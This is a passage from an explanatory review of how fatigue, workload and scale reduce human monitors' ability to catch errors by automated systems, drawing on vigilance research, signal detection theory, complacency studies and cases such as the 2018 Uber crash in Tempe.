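# Fatigue, workload and scale in the human monitoring of automated systems

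## What a monitor has to do, and the terms for how it fails

Human monitoring of automated systems means having a person, the monitor, watch a machine that works unaided and step in when it errs. Control-room staff do this in power stations and chemical plants, pilots do it with an autopilot, and software engineers now do it with AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The law sometimes requires it, as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does for the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Psychologists and engineers have studied monitoring since the 1940s, mostly under the name of human factors, and much of what they have found is discouraging. People monitor poorly both when very little happens and when too much does. A monitor's span is the number of machines, patients, agents or cases they are responsible for at one time.

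On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, and the employee in the driver's seat had only that car to monitor, a span of one. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and never predicted her path. The monitor was looking down at the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), estimates that an attentive monitor would have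 had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond.

Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and this monitor had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. Company records for the preceding year and a half list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode across the fleet, and the test car hit something in only two of them. Errors with consequences were therefore rare, though the system was still in development and had no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The NTSB found no evidence that the monitor was fatigued. It attributed the crash to her distraction by her phone, which was streaming a television show, and described that distraction as typical of complacency, which means checking a machine less than its real error rate warrants because it has been reliable.

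### From operating to supervising

A driver who steers has to watch the road, because steering fails at once otherwise. When software steers, watching the road becomes a separate duty, and neglecting it usually has no immediate consequence. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. In the strict sense defined by the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan, one or more people intermittently program a computer and continually receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop by repeatedly measuring the process, comparing the result with a target and making corrections. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) points out that automation of this kind changes human work more than it replaces it, often in ways the designers did not intend.

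A supervisor can have either of two kinds of authority. Under approval, the machine waits for the supervisor's permission before each action. Under intervention, it goes ahead unless somebody stops it. An absent approver holds up the work, so people soon find out. When a supervisor who should intervene is absent, there is no visible effect until the machine errs, and then the error goes ahead because nobody stops it. Approval, however, takes human time and effort for every action, good or bad. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites a 1980 experiment in which a computer aid made overall performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

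Many systems mix the two. Waymo's robotaxis drive themselves but can send questions to a remote human agent. On 12 January 2026, one of them stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, and prompted an agent in Novi, Michigan, to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered no, and the car drove past the bus. No crash followed, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), which relays the federal investigators' preliminary findings. The agent gave the wrong answer even though the car had already spotted the bus. How often agents make this kind of error is unknown. Waymo's statement in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* cites thousands of safe school-bus encounters a week, against at least two dozen violations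 in Austin up to that point, but neither figure separates the car's mistakes from the agents'.

It also matters whether the machine signals that it needs help. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as monitoring plus intervening. They distinguish handover, where a person takes over because the machine has failed or reached the limit of its competence, from error detection, where the person has to identify inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. The Tempe drive included both. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted the monitor that its automated system was disengaging, and she took manual control within three seconds. Before the crash, the car sounded an alert only about 0.2 seconds ahead of the impact, too late to help. A company that tests how fast its monitors answer an alarm therefore learns very little about whether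 they will catch an error that triggers no alarm, or triggers one too late.

### The steps of a catch

To catch an error a monitor has to notice that something has happened, recognise it as an error, and act while action can still help. Gaube and colleagues make a similar point when they say that intervention takes both the understanding to see that action is needed and the control to carry it out. The steps come in sequence, so their chances multiply:

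hit rate = P(notice) × P(recognise, once noticed) × P(act in time, once recognised)

The hit rate is the share of real errors that the monitor catches. If each of the three steps succeeds nine times in ten, the hit rate is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. More than a quarter of the errors get through, even though each step usually succeeds.

In Tempe the monitor noticed the pedestrian too late to act. Even an attentive driver would probably have seen her only as the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact, and would have had to brake fully within the next 1.9 seconds to avoid hitting her. In Austin the failure was in recognition.

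Fatigue, workload (how much of the monitor's capacity the task takes up) and scale can each cause a failure at any of these points. A tired monitor may look at a display without taking it in, a busy one may be looking at something else, and one with eight machines may not have the right display open. To recognize an error, the monitor has to compare what the machine did with what it should have done. Time pressure can cut this comparison short, and in a more varied operation the monitor knows each part less well. Fatigue also slows the monitor's response, and when there are many machines to monitor, an error may have to wait while the monitor handles another.

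Even a monitor with only one machine may need time to return to the task. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites work on automated vehicles reporting that people often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they take over. The Tempe monitor answered an alert in three seconds, so the longer figure presumably reflects the time it takes to understand the situation again.

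### Hits, misses and false alarms

An error that the monitor catches is a hit, and one that gets through is a miss. A false alarm occurs when the monitor treats correct behaviour by the machine as an error. The hit rate is the share of errors that the monitor catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct behaviour that the monitor treats as an error. Judging a monitor requires both rates, because one who stops the machine every minute will have an excellent hit rate but raise too many false alarms to be useful.

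Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that developed around problems such as reading radar screens, uses these two rates to calculate sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the monitor can tell errors from normal behaviour. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the monitor requires before calling something an error.

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

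c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z takes a share and gives the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that share of the curve below it. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84 percent lies below the point one standard deviation up, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.05) is about −1.64. A d′ of zero means that the monitor cannot tell errors from normal behaviour. A c of zero means that the share of errors the monitor misses equals the share of correct behaviour he or she flags as errors. A positive c goes with more misses and fewer false alarms.

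Suppose that a monitor catches 80 percent of errors at the start of a watch and 60 percent an hour later. The false-alarm rate decides what has happened (the figures are invented for the arithmetic):

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| An hour later, if the monitor has grown reluctant | 60% | 1.3% | 2.48 | 0.99 |
| An hour later, if the monitor has grown less able | 60% | 14.5% | 1.31 | 0.40 |

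The reluctant monitor can still tell errors from normal behaviour as well as before, but needs more evidence before reporting one. A manager can recover the lost hits by asking for more reports and accepting more false alarms. Asking the less able monitor for more reports would produce many more false alarms, because that monitor's ability to discriminate has declined. The likelier remedies there are rest, a better display or less to watch. The vigilance decrement, the fall in detection as a watch goes on, can in principle have either cause.

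These measures are harder to use outside the laboratory. If a week of work contains five real errors, one more miss lowers the hit rate by 20 percentage points. A hit rate of 1 has an infinite z-score, so analysts have to adjust it by convention before they can calculate d′. Continuous monitoring also has no natural count of correct behaviours, so the false-alarm rate depends on how finely the analyst divides the time. And many experiments score a button press as a hit, so their d′ measures whether people notice and recognise errors, but not whether they could have stopped the machine in time.

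### Situation awareness and being out of the loop

Detection scores record whether a monitor missed something, but not what the monitor knew at the time. To describe that knowledge, researchers use the concept of situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. In Tempe, perception would have meant seeing a figure with a bicycle in the left-hand lane. Understanding would have meant realising that she was walking across the car's path and that the car was not slowing down, and anticipation would have meant judging that the car would reach her in under four seconds.

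Endsley measures situation awareness by running a simulation, freezing it at moments the participants cannot predict, blanking the displays and asking questions, such as which aircraft is nearest and which will need attention next. The researcher then compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. This gives an objective score, but it interrupts the task, relies on memory and is poorly suited to live operations. An easier method is to ask people afterwards to rate their own awareness. This works almost anywhere, but monitors who missed an event do not know that they missed it.

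People who supervise a process tend to have less of this awareness than people who run it. The resulting trouble is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Somon and colleagues say it includes lost situation awareness, over-reliance on the machine, lower vigilance and poorer decisions. The problem gets worse as automation becomes more reliable, because people pay less attention to the automation and are less able to step in when it fails. Saghafian and colleagues discuss this effect, which Endsley called the automation conundrum.

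Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had set out much of the reasoning in 1983, in a five-page paper on process plants with some examples from flight decks. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the remaining tasks of monitoring the automation and taking over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill, which decays without use. It also requires knowing what the plant is currently doing, and manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to find this out. When operators have to take over, the process is already going wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual but are unlikely to have either.

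Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments as proof that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when little happens, and she concludes that automatic alarms have to do this watching. She also argues that a person asked to check a computer's decisions has "an impossible task". The computer is used because it decides faster and on more information than a human can, so nobody can follow its decisions in real time. The monitor can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and has no standard for doing so if the computer was installed because human judgement is inadequate.

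That conclusion applies to decisions that the machine makes better than its monitor could, so it does not cover Tempe, where any driver who was looking could have recognised a pedestrian. The rest of the paper has held up well for an argument with so few numbers. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) returns to Bainbridge's point, awkward for employers, that monitors cannot really be unskilled, because an unskilled person would not know what to look for and would be useless in a take-over. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, might require the most spending on training.

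### Kinds of fatigue

"Fatigue" covers several conditions with different remedies. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) reviews the research, mostly with drivers of partly automated cars in mind, and distinguishes three kinds of fatigue. Sleep-related fatigue comes from sleeping too little, being awake too long, or working at an hour when the body clock favours sleep. Active fatigue comes from sustained mental load. Passive fatigue comes from monotonous tasks, which offer too little stimulation, so arousal drops and attention wanders.

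Psychologists long treated overload and underload as rival explanations of why people stop detecting things. Chong and Baldwin argue that they describe different dimensions of fatigue, active and passive. This seems sensible, though the evidence is firmer for some parts than for others. For passive fatigue, which comes from underload, they cite a driving-simulator experiment in which people supervised automated steering and speed control. The participants' pupils shrank steadily, a sign of falling arousal, they reported more mind-wandering by the end, and their responses to occasional odd sounds tended to slow. Active fatigue, which comes from overload, is less well understood. It is usually explained as effort using up mental "resources", but researchers haven't agreed on what those are, and the brain's energy use barely changes between rest and hard thinking. Chong and Baldwin hypothesize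 that the cause is instead a build-up of load at the connections between brain cells.

For staffing, the same measure can help with one kind of fatigue and worsen another. Extra tasks may make a bored monitor more alert, but they will further strain one who is overloaded. A break helps with overload or monotony but does not replace a night's sleep. A finding of "no fatigue" may likewise hold for one kind and not another. The NTSB based its finding in the Tempe case on interviews, phone records and witness accounts. It reconstructed that the monitor had an opportunity to sleep for about seven hours before the day of the crash and more than twelve on earlier nights. She had started her shift about two and a half hours before the crash and had spent about 45 minutes of it driving. Such evidence is useful for assessing sleep and hours worked, but much less so for assessing boredom. Monotony on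 that drive cannot explain why she picked up the phone, however, because the television show was already streaming when she pulled out onto the public road.

### What grows when an operation grows

Operational scale is how much there is to watch: the number of machines, the rate of events that need judgement, and the size and variety of the environment. Bainbridge similarly thought that the right solution for a process plant would depend on the size and complexity of the process, how fast it changes, how often it fails, and how much the product and surroundings vary.

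Load can rise even when the number of machines stays the same. When the Tempe monitor began her training, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. Each monitor still had one car, but the NTSB concluded that the change had increased the demands on the remaining person, who now had to look away from the road to log events, and had removed someone who might have seen the hazard or reminded the driver of her duties. Load also depends on the environment. Waymo's remote agents in Novi, Michigan, dealt with the school bus in Austin and, Land Line reports, a collision between a Waymo car and a student in Santa Monica, California. However many cars each agent handles, their work covers streets in several states.

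Most experiments vary only one of these parts, or vary two and report one. If a study raises the span from four drones to eight, and each drone produces three events an hour, the total rises from 12 events an hour to 24. A drop in the hit rate could then come from the extra drones or from the extra events. To isolate the effect of span, the experimenter has to halve the rate per drone so that the total stays at 12. Variety needs its own comparison, because watching eight drones over one wheat field is a very different job from watching eight over eight different towns, even when the span and event rate are the same.

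## Estimating how far detection falls during a watch

A monitor's hit rate can fall during a watch even when the machine, the displays and the number of errors stay the same. In the Second World War, Royal Air Force radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay missed more of the blips that indicated German submarines the longer they had been watching. They were well trained and had obvious reasons to try hard. The RAF asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and the experiments he published in 1948 began the laboratory study of vigilance.

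### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a plain white face and a single pointer. The pointer moved the same distance every second but occasionally skipped a step, and participants had to report each skip. Shalev's short 2022 account, *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, gives a rate of 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. At these rates, only one movement in 100 to 150 was a skip.

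Participants missed many more skips after the first half hour than during it. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a 1993 review chapter, reports that detection fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Performance recovered fully in people who rested for half an hour between half-hour watches.

Two other variations give some evidence about the cause. In one, participants also had to listen for a telephone, which rang once, after an hour, with a message encouraging them to try harder. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but detection rose sharply after the message, so they could evidently still see the skips after an hour of watching. In the other, a second display showed an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour, and Mackworth had warned participants to expect more signals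 then. This made no difference to their performance, so telling people in advance that part of a watch is important may do very little.

Later experiments with many different tasks gave a similar time course. According to the National Academies, the decline in detection is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. In very demanding tasks it can begin within the first few minutes.

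This has an awkward consequence for anyone drawing up a rota. Suppose that the hit rate starts at 85 percent, falls steadily to 75 percent over half an hour and then stays there. A monitor who watches for 30 minutes averages 80 percent. One who watches for two hours averages about 76 percent. Cutting the watch to a quarter of its length gains fewer than four percentage points, because most of the loss happens early and even a short watch includes it. (The figures are invented, apart from the rough size and timing of the fall.)

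### The "15 percent in 30 minutes" figure

Recent papers often state that detection falls by 15 percent in 30 minutes of monotonous work. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to "a study", and *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues, 2020), which shares an author with it, uses almost the same sentence. The order of their references suggests that both took the figure from a 2008 experiment by Nathalie Pattyn and colleagues on whether boredom or mental fatigue causes the decrement. Fifteen percent is also the top of the range that general accounts give for the decline in Mackworth's clock test, 60 years earlier, so the figure may predate the 2008 experiment.

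Whatever its origin, the figure is incomplete because it does not specify whether the fall is in percentage points or is a percentage of the original hits. A monitor who begins at 90 percent ends at 75 percent after losing 15 percentage points, and at 76.5 percent after losing 15 percent of the original hits. For a monitor who begins at 60 percent, the gap is wider, at 45 and 51 percent. The figure also omits how visible the signals were and how often they came, both of which affect the size of the fall.

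The National Academies chapter summarizes what is known about these influences. People detect signals more often and more steadily when the signals are stronger or last longer, up to about four seconds. They also do better when signals come at regular intervals. When a signal can appear in several places, they do worse overall and tend to favour the places where signals are most likely. Performance generally holds up better on listening tasks than on visual ones, and presenting the same signal both visually and aurally works better than either alone.

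The rate of background events, the normal events that a monitor has to inspect and dismiss, may matter most. In Mackworth's test, these were the ordinary movements of the pointer. When background events come faster, people detect fewer signals, respond more slowly and usually show a steeper decline. Several experimenters found this effect even when they kept the probability that an event was a signal constant, so it isn't only because each event is less likely to be one. Irregular timing also worsens performance, since the monitor can no longer rest between events. Detection may therefore fall further during a half-hour watch over a busy system than over a quiet one, even if both systems make errors at the same rate per event.

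### Fewer hits without poorer perception

A monitor's hit rate can fall simply because the monitor has grown more reluctant to report. For example, a monitor might start a watch with 84 percent hits and 16 percent false alarms (d′ of about 2.0, c of 0) and later have 69 percent hits and 7 percent false alarms (d′ of 1.97, c of about 0.5). The miss rate has nearly doubled, but sensitivity, measured by d′, has hardly changed.

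The National Academies chapter concludes that hits usually decline because participants become more reluctant to report a signal. False alarms tend to fall along with hits, and d′ often hardly changes. Participants probably start out expecting fairly frequent signals, then sensibly become more cautious as they learn that signals are rare. If so, part of the classic decrement comes from learning the true odds, and the decrement should be smaller in experienced monitors who already know them.

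Sensitivity itself does fall in some tasks. Raja Parasuraman and Roy Davies proposed in 1977 that this happens when events come quickly and the monitor must compare each one with a standard held in memory. Later writers put the threshold for a fast rate at about 24 events a minute. A monitor who can see the correct value beside the actual one is better placed than one who has to remember it. Judi See and colleagues confirmed in a 1995 meta-analysis that sensitivity falls more in harder tasks. Other experimenters produced rapid losses just by making the signals blurred or faint.

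David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek questioned in 2016 how far even these losses are real. They argued that many modern experiments produce so few false alarms that a further drop cannot be seen, so an increase in caution looks like a loss of sensitivity. If a monitor's hit rate drops from 84 to 69 percent while the true false-alarm rate drops from 0.5 to 0.1 percent, sensitivity stays the same, with d′ at about 3.6. But an experiment with only 100 normal events cannot measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. If the analyst uses 0.5 percent for both periods, d′ appears to fall to about 3.1.

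Lapses of attention can also look like a loss of sensitivity. If the monitor with 84 percent hits and 16 percent false alarms stops paying attention for a quarter of the events and reports nothing during them, hits fall to 63 percent and false alarms to 12 percent. The calculated d′ then falls from 2.0 to 1.5, even though the monitor perceives signals as well as ever when looking. In 2021, Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani tried to separate lapses from changes in caution and sensitivity by varying the strength of the signals. A monitor who has become cautious will still report a very obvious signal, but one who is not attending will miss it. They found evidence of greater caution, poorer sensitivity and more lapses.

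No single mechanism is likely to win out across all tasks, but the balance seems fairly clear.

Monitors' caution about reporting signals accounts for much of the decline when signals are plain and rare, and their sensitivity falls when signals are faint, fast or hard to remember. Lapses of attention can occur in either case, and asking for more reports will not fix them. A log of only the errors people caught cannot show which of these causes is responsible.

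### Why detection falls

Psychologists have offered three main explanations, and they differ in what they predict about rest and difficulty.

| Explanation | Effect of a break | Effect of a more demanding task |
|---|---|---|
| Watching depletes a limited supply of attention | Detection recovers, because the supply does | The decline is faster |
| The task offers too little stimulation, so the mind wanders | Detection recovers if the break brings a change | The decline is slower, because the task holds attention |
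| Staying on task costs more and more compared with doing something else | Detection recovers if the monitor gets to do the other thing | It depends on whether the task also becomes more rewarding |

All three theories predict that breaks help, so Mackworth's finding of full recovery after half an hour's rest does not favour any of them. Varying the task's difficulty ought to distinguish them better, but the results conflict. The depletion theory explains why sensitivity falls more when discriminations are harder. It also fits a 1963 experiment, described by the National Academies, in which Harry Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once and found that detection declined from the first signal.

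Jack Adams and his colleagues got nearly the opposite result in the same decade. Their participants watched between 6 and 36 sources, any of which could produce a signal at any moment, and showed little or no decrement over several hours. They still missed a fair number of signals throughout, so a stable detection rate does not prove good monitoring. Later experimenters also reduced the decrement by making a task more mentally demanding, but it returned once demand rose above a fairly low level.

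Mind wandering explains why moderate demand helps. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews studies in which people's thoughts were off the task 24 to 60 percent of the time, and more often when the task was long, easy or familiar. In one of these studies, Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler had pilots fly simulated approaches to an airport and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about. When the pilots had more automation and nothing to do, they spent more of their time thinking about unrelated matters instead of planning the flight ahead. Gouraud and colleagues suspect that mind wandering is linked to complacency, but they leave open whether people stop checking because their minds wander or let their minds wander because they see no need to check.

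Underload does not easily explain why people rate many vigilance tasks as hard and stressful, or why a fainter signal, which should demand more attention, makes the decline worse. Mackworth's extra display also didn't help anyone.

The cost explanation draws heavily on a 2013 paper by Robert Kurzban and colleagues, who argued that the feeling of effort reflects the value of whatever else one could be doing. This explains well why the telephone message restored detection without any rest. If the monitor had used up some mental resource, the message should not have restored it. But researchers seldom measure the value of the alternatives, so the theory can accommodate almost any result after the fact.

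Much of the conflict probably arises because "difficult" can mean either that errors are harder to see or that the monitor has more to do. The first usually hurts detection, but the second sometimes helps. In a 2005 drone simulation, Gunn and colleagues found that detection of threat warnings declined during a session of about 32 minutes. In a 2007 follow-up, Parsons and colleagues let participants destroy each threat with the mouse after detecting it, and the decline disappeared. Practice can also help. The National Academies chapter describes an experiment in which detection held steady once several hundred trials had made the response automatic, but declined as usual on tasks that still needed deliberate effort.

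### Sleep loss and time of day

A tired monitor starts the watch at a disadvantage, which a quiet watch makes worse. Around 1960 the Cambridge psychologist Robert Wilkinson showed that one night without sleep impaired performance on long, unstimulating tests, but not on complex or exciting ones. Watching a reliable machine is close to the worst case because it is long and unstimulating. A sleepy monitor may do well on a short, lively alertness test at the start of a shift and then miss things during the quiet hours that follow.

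The effects of short sleep add up over days. In 2003 Hans Van Dongen and colleagues restricted volunteers to four or six hours in bed each night for two weeks. They used several measures, including the psychomotor vigilance task, in which people press a key as soon as a signal appears and a response slower than half a second counts as a lapse. By the end, even the six-hour group performed about as badly as people who had gone without sleep for a night or more. The volunteers were largely unaware of how impaired they had become, so asking monitors whether they feel fit to work is a weak check.

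The body clock matters even after adequate sleep. Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker pooled industrial accident and injury records in 2003 and estimated that risk was about 30 percent higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. This figure cannot be converted into a hit rate, because accidents are not the same as missed signals and night work differs from day work in other ways. Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026) conclude in *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* that workload, time at the desk, time of day and the passivity that automation brings all affect vigilance, and that none acts independently. An estimate therefore cannot simply subtract ten points for the first half hour and another fixed amount for the night.

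### Experiments closer to real monitoring

Mackworth's participants watched one pointer and had no automation. A simulation published in 2018 was closer to a modern monitoring job. For two hours, 131 psychology students at the University of Central Florida each looked after four drones, with about two tasks a minute. In the harder of the two main tasks, they checked whether the software had correctly marked the enemy tanks in a photograph. Enemy and friendly tanks differed only slightly in shape. In the easier task, they checked the software's count of green diamonds on a map. The software was right 86.7 percent of the time for about half the students and 60 percent of the time for the others.

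Accuracy on the tank task with the poorer software was fairly stable for 45 minutes, declined over the next hour, and recovered in the last 15 minutes. At its lowest it was about two standard deviations below its starting level. The students with better software had a shorter and shallower dip. Accuracy on the diamond task was unsteady in the first hour but mostly held up in the second. The decline on the tank task came much later than the 20 to 35 minutes of the classic experiments. The students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, so motivation probably explains the final recovery better than a sudden return of capacity does.

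The decline occurred even though the students rated the workload low, at 32 to 40 out of 100. On the tank task, they also agreed with the software less often as time went on, even when it was usually right. The researchers had expected tired people to rely on it more. They suggest that the students found checking the software's advice another chore and began to ignore it. The participants were students rather than trained operators. Each 15-minute period also contained only seven to nine tasks of each kind, so one mistake changes an individual's score by more than ten points.

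*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026) found no credible change in accuracy over the session. Twelve volunteers supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes, with a short break in the middle. After waits of 8 to 92 seconds, the autopilot changed the altitude, speed, heading or flaps for three seconds, and the volunteers judged whether the change followed a rule. About 90 percent of their judgements were correct. They responded more slowly after longer waits, but the estimated slope implies a difference of only about a quarter of a second between the shortest and longest waits.

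The researchers excluded every trial in which a volunteer gave no answer, about one in ten, so the 90 percent figure is not a hit rate. For someone supervising a real autopilot, failing to respond is a miss. Counting those trials as failures lowers the share of correct responses to roughly 81 percent. Excluding them also makes it impossible to tell from the analysis whether they became more common as the session went on.

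The volunteers blinked more often and for longer as the session went on, which suggests declining alertness. After long waits, however, they moved their eyes less and fixed on one spot for longer. So 90 minutes of work and 90 seconds of waiting seem to affect people differently. The eye measurements gave little warning of slow responses. At best, they correctly predicted whether the next response would be fast or slow 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

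Researchers have made many more such attempts in air traffic control. Aich and colleagues found 34 studies that met their criteria, most with 10 to 30 participants and most in simulators. Nearly two-thirds of the studies used professional controllers. In 20 of the studies, researchers trained software to recognise a controller's state from brain activity, eye movements or other signals, with reported accuracies from 64 to almost 100 percent. The highest figures generally come from software tested on the same people whose data trained it, and none of the studies validated a vigilance prediction model in live operations.

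Even an accurate model of that kind would not settle the staffing question. Sebastiani and colleagues, for example, recorded brain activity while professional controllers supervised largely automated traffic for 45 minutes, and could classify their vigilance as high or low with up to 84 percent accuracy. But a supervisor cannot work out from that classification how many conflicts between aircraft a controller would have missed. Aich and colleagues explain that this number is hard to get from real work because a lapse of attention leaves no trace in the logs, and an investigator cannot reconstruct where somebody was looking before a near miss.

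### Does the laboratory exaggerate?

Critics have argued since at least the 1980s that laboratory conditions cause part of the decrement. People at work talk, stand up, answer the phone and do other tasks, and these interruptions may give them the rest that experimenters forbid. Peter Hancock has also blamed the displays in typical experiments, which bore people and give them no control over the task. Joel Warm and his colleagues replied that automation is turning more and more real jobs into this kind of passive watching.

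Incident records offer the critics little support, but they are also weak evidence. Gouraud and colleagues cite an analysis of reports to NASA's aviation safety database, in which 77 percent of the incidents with suspected over-reliance on automation also involved a probable failure of vigilance. This shows that such failures happen to professionals. It cannot show how often they happen or whether they become more common as a watch goes on, because nobody files a report about an uneventful flight.

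The best workplace test comes from breast screening in England. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches, and ordinarily both may go through a batch in the same order. If readers tire, the women at the end of the batch get two tired readers. In 2016, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues published a randomised trial in 46 screening centres, with 360 readers and nearly 1.2 million women. For half the batches, the second reader worked in the opposite order, so that each reader saw first the women the other saw last. If detection fell substantially during a batch, readers should have found more cancers this way. They detected cancer in 0.88 percent of women with opposite orders and 0.87 percent with the same order, a difference well within chance.

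A 2024 analysis of the same programme by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that readers became faster and raised fewer false alarms as they worked through a batch, with no significant change in the share of cancers they detected. In signal detection terms, their performance improved. This is strong evidence against applying Mackworth's figure to every job that involves looking for rare things.

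The mammogram evidence is much weaker for a person watching a machine that seldom needs them. A mammogram reader sets the pace, must decide every case, and works through a batch of about 35 before a natural stopping point. Lapses are also easier to notice, because the next case does not appear until the reader has dealt with the current one. The Tempe driver had none of these safeguards. Somebody who reviews an AI system's decisions one by one, at their own speed, is closer to the mammogram reader, so a manager could reasonably assume no decline within a short batch until measurements show otherwise. If somebody watches a continuous display for faint or brief errors and has little else to do, a manager could sensibly plan for detection to fall by 10 to 15 percentage points within the first half hour, and by more if events are fast or the monitor is short of sleep.

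## Allowing for the rarity of errors and the reliability of the machine

Even a rested monitor can miss an error in the first minute of a watch. Someone who has seen a machine get things right many times tends to check it less often and to want stronger evidence before calling anything an error. Any decline over the watch adds to this effect. A starting hit rate taken from a test with many errors will therefore probably be too high for a real watch.

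### Reliability that never changes

Investigators blamed accidents on complacency long before experiments showed that it makes people miss things. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) present their results in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* as the first such evidence. In two experiments, 40 people flew a simple flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They kept the aircraft on target by hand and managed its fuel while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

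The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected. Later accounts put high reliability at 87.5 percent and low reliability at about 56 percent. Reliability stayed high or low throughout for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were catching far fewer of the routine's failures than those with alternating reliability. Later accounts usually say that the constant group caught about 33 percent of these failures and the alternating group about 82 percent.

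Some of the constant-reliability participants had automation that was consistently poor. Apparently, even a poor machine can make people complacent if it is predictable. Participants whose automation varied in reliability had a reason to keep monitoring it.

When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. Participants with three tasks could presumably see the failures just as well, but gave their attention to the two manual tasks. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) cites another study in which people caught fewer of a machine's errors when they had other tasks to do. Anyone who staffs a watch therefore needs to know the monitor's other duties, including paperwork that seems too minor to list.

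A monitor with nothing else to do is not necessarily safe. Even the better automation in the 1993 study missed one malfunction in eight, so participants met its failures every few minutes. A machine that makes an error once a month gives its monitor far less reason to look, and a monitor without a second task may turn to something else, as the Uber driver in Tempe did with her phone.

Experience offers limited protection against complacency. In a simulation that Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman reported in 2005, experienced air traffic controllers used an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid missed a conflict, fewer controllers caught it than when they worked without the aid. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does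 not overcome it.

### How a monitor learns to stop checking

People who monitor a reliable machine can come to check it less and less, through a process psychologists call "learned carelessness". A new monitor usually begins by checking often. Nearly every check finds that the machine was right, so checking starts to feel like wasted effort. One day the monitor is busy and skips a check, and nothing bad happens. The time saved is a small reward, which makes it easier to skip the next one.

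This is hard to correct because a monitor who doesn't look doesn't find out about errors. Suppose a machine errs once in every 100 actions, and a monitor recognises every error they look at. A monitor who checks all of the first 300 actions has a 5 percent chance of finding no errors, while one who checks only 30 of them has a 74 percent chance. The second monitor will probably conclude that the machine is close to perfect, and will feel justified in checking even less.

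The process can reverse when an error is too obvious to miss. Trust then drops sharply and recovers slowly. But if an error's consequences appear weeks later or in another department, the monitor may never connect them with the check they skipped.

Learned carelessness is easy to confuse with boredom, since in both cases the person monitoring stops looking. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) tested in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* whether a reliable machine also makes the mind wander more. Sixteen volunteers supervised an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles, in two sessions of about 50 minutes on separate days. The autopilot turned the wrong way in 40 percent of encounters on one day and 7 percent on the other. Every couple of minutes, the volunteers filled in a questionnaire about what they had been thinking about.

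The participants trusted the worse autopilot less and found it more demanding to supervise, but their distrust evidently did not stop their minds from wandering. Thoughts unrelated to the task rose with both autopilots, from 30 percent of answers in the first ten minutes to 47 percent in the last ten. The study found no significant difference between the two autopilots, though with 16 people it could easily have missed a modest one.

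### Missing things because they are rare

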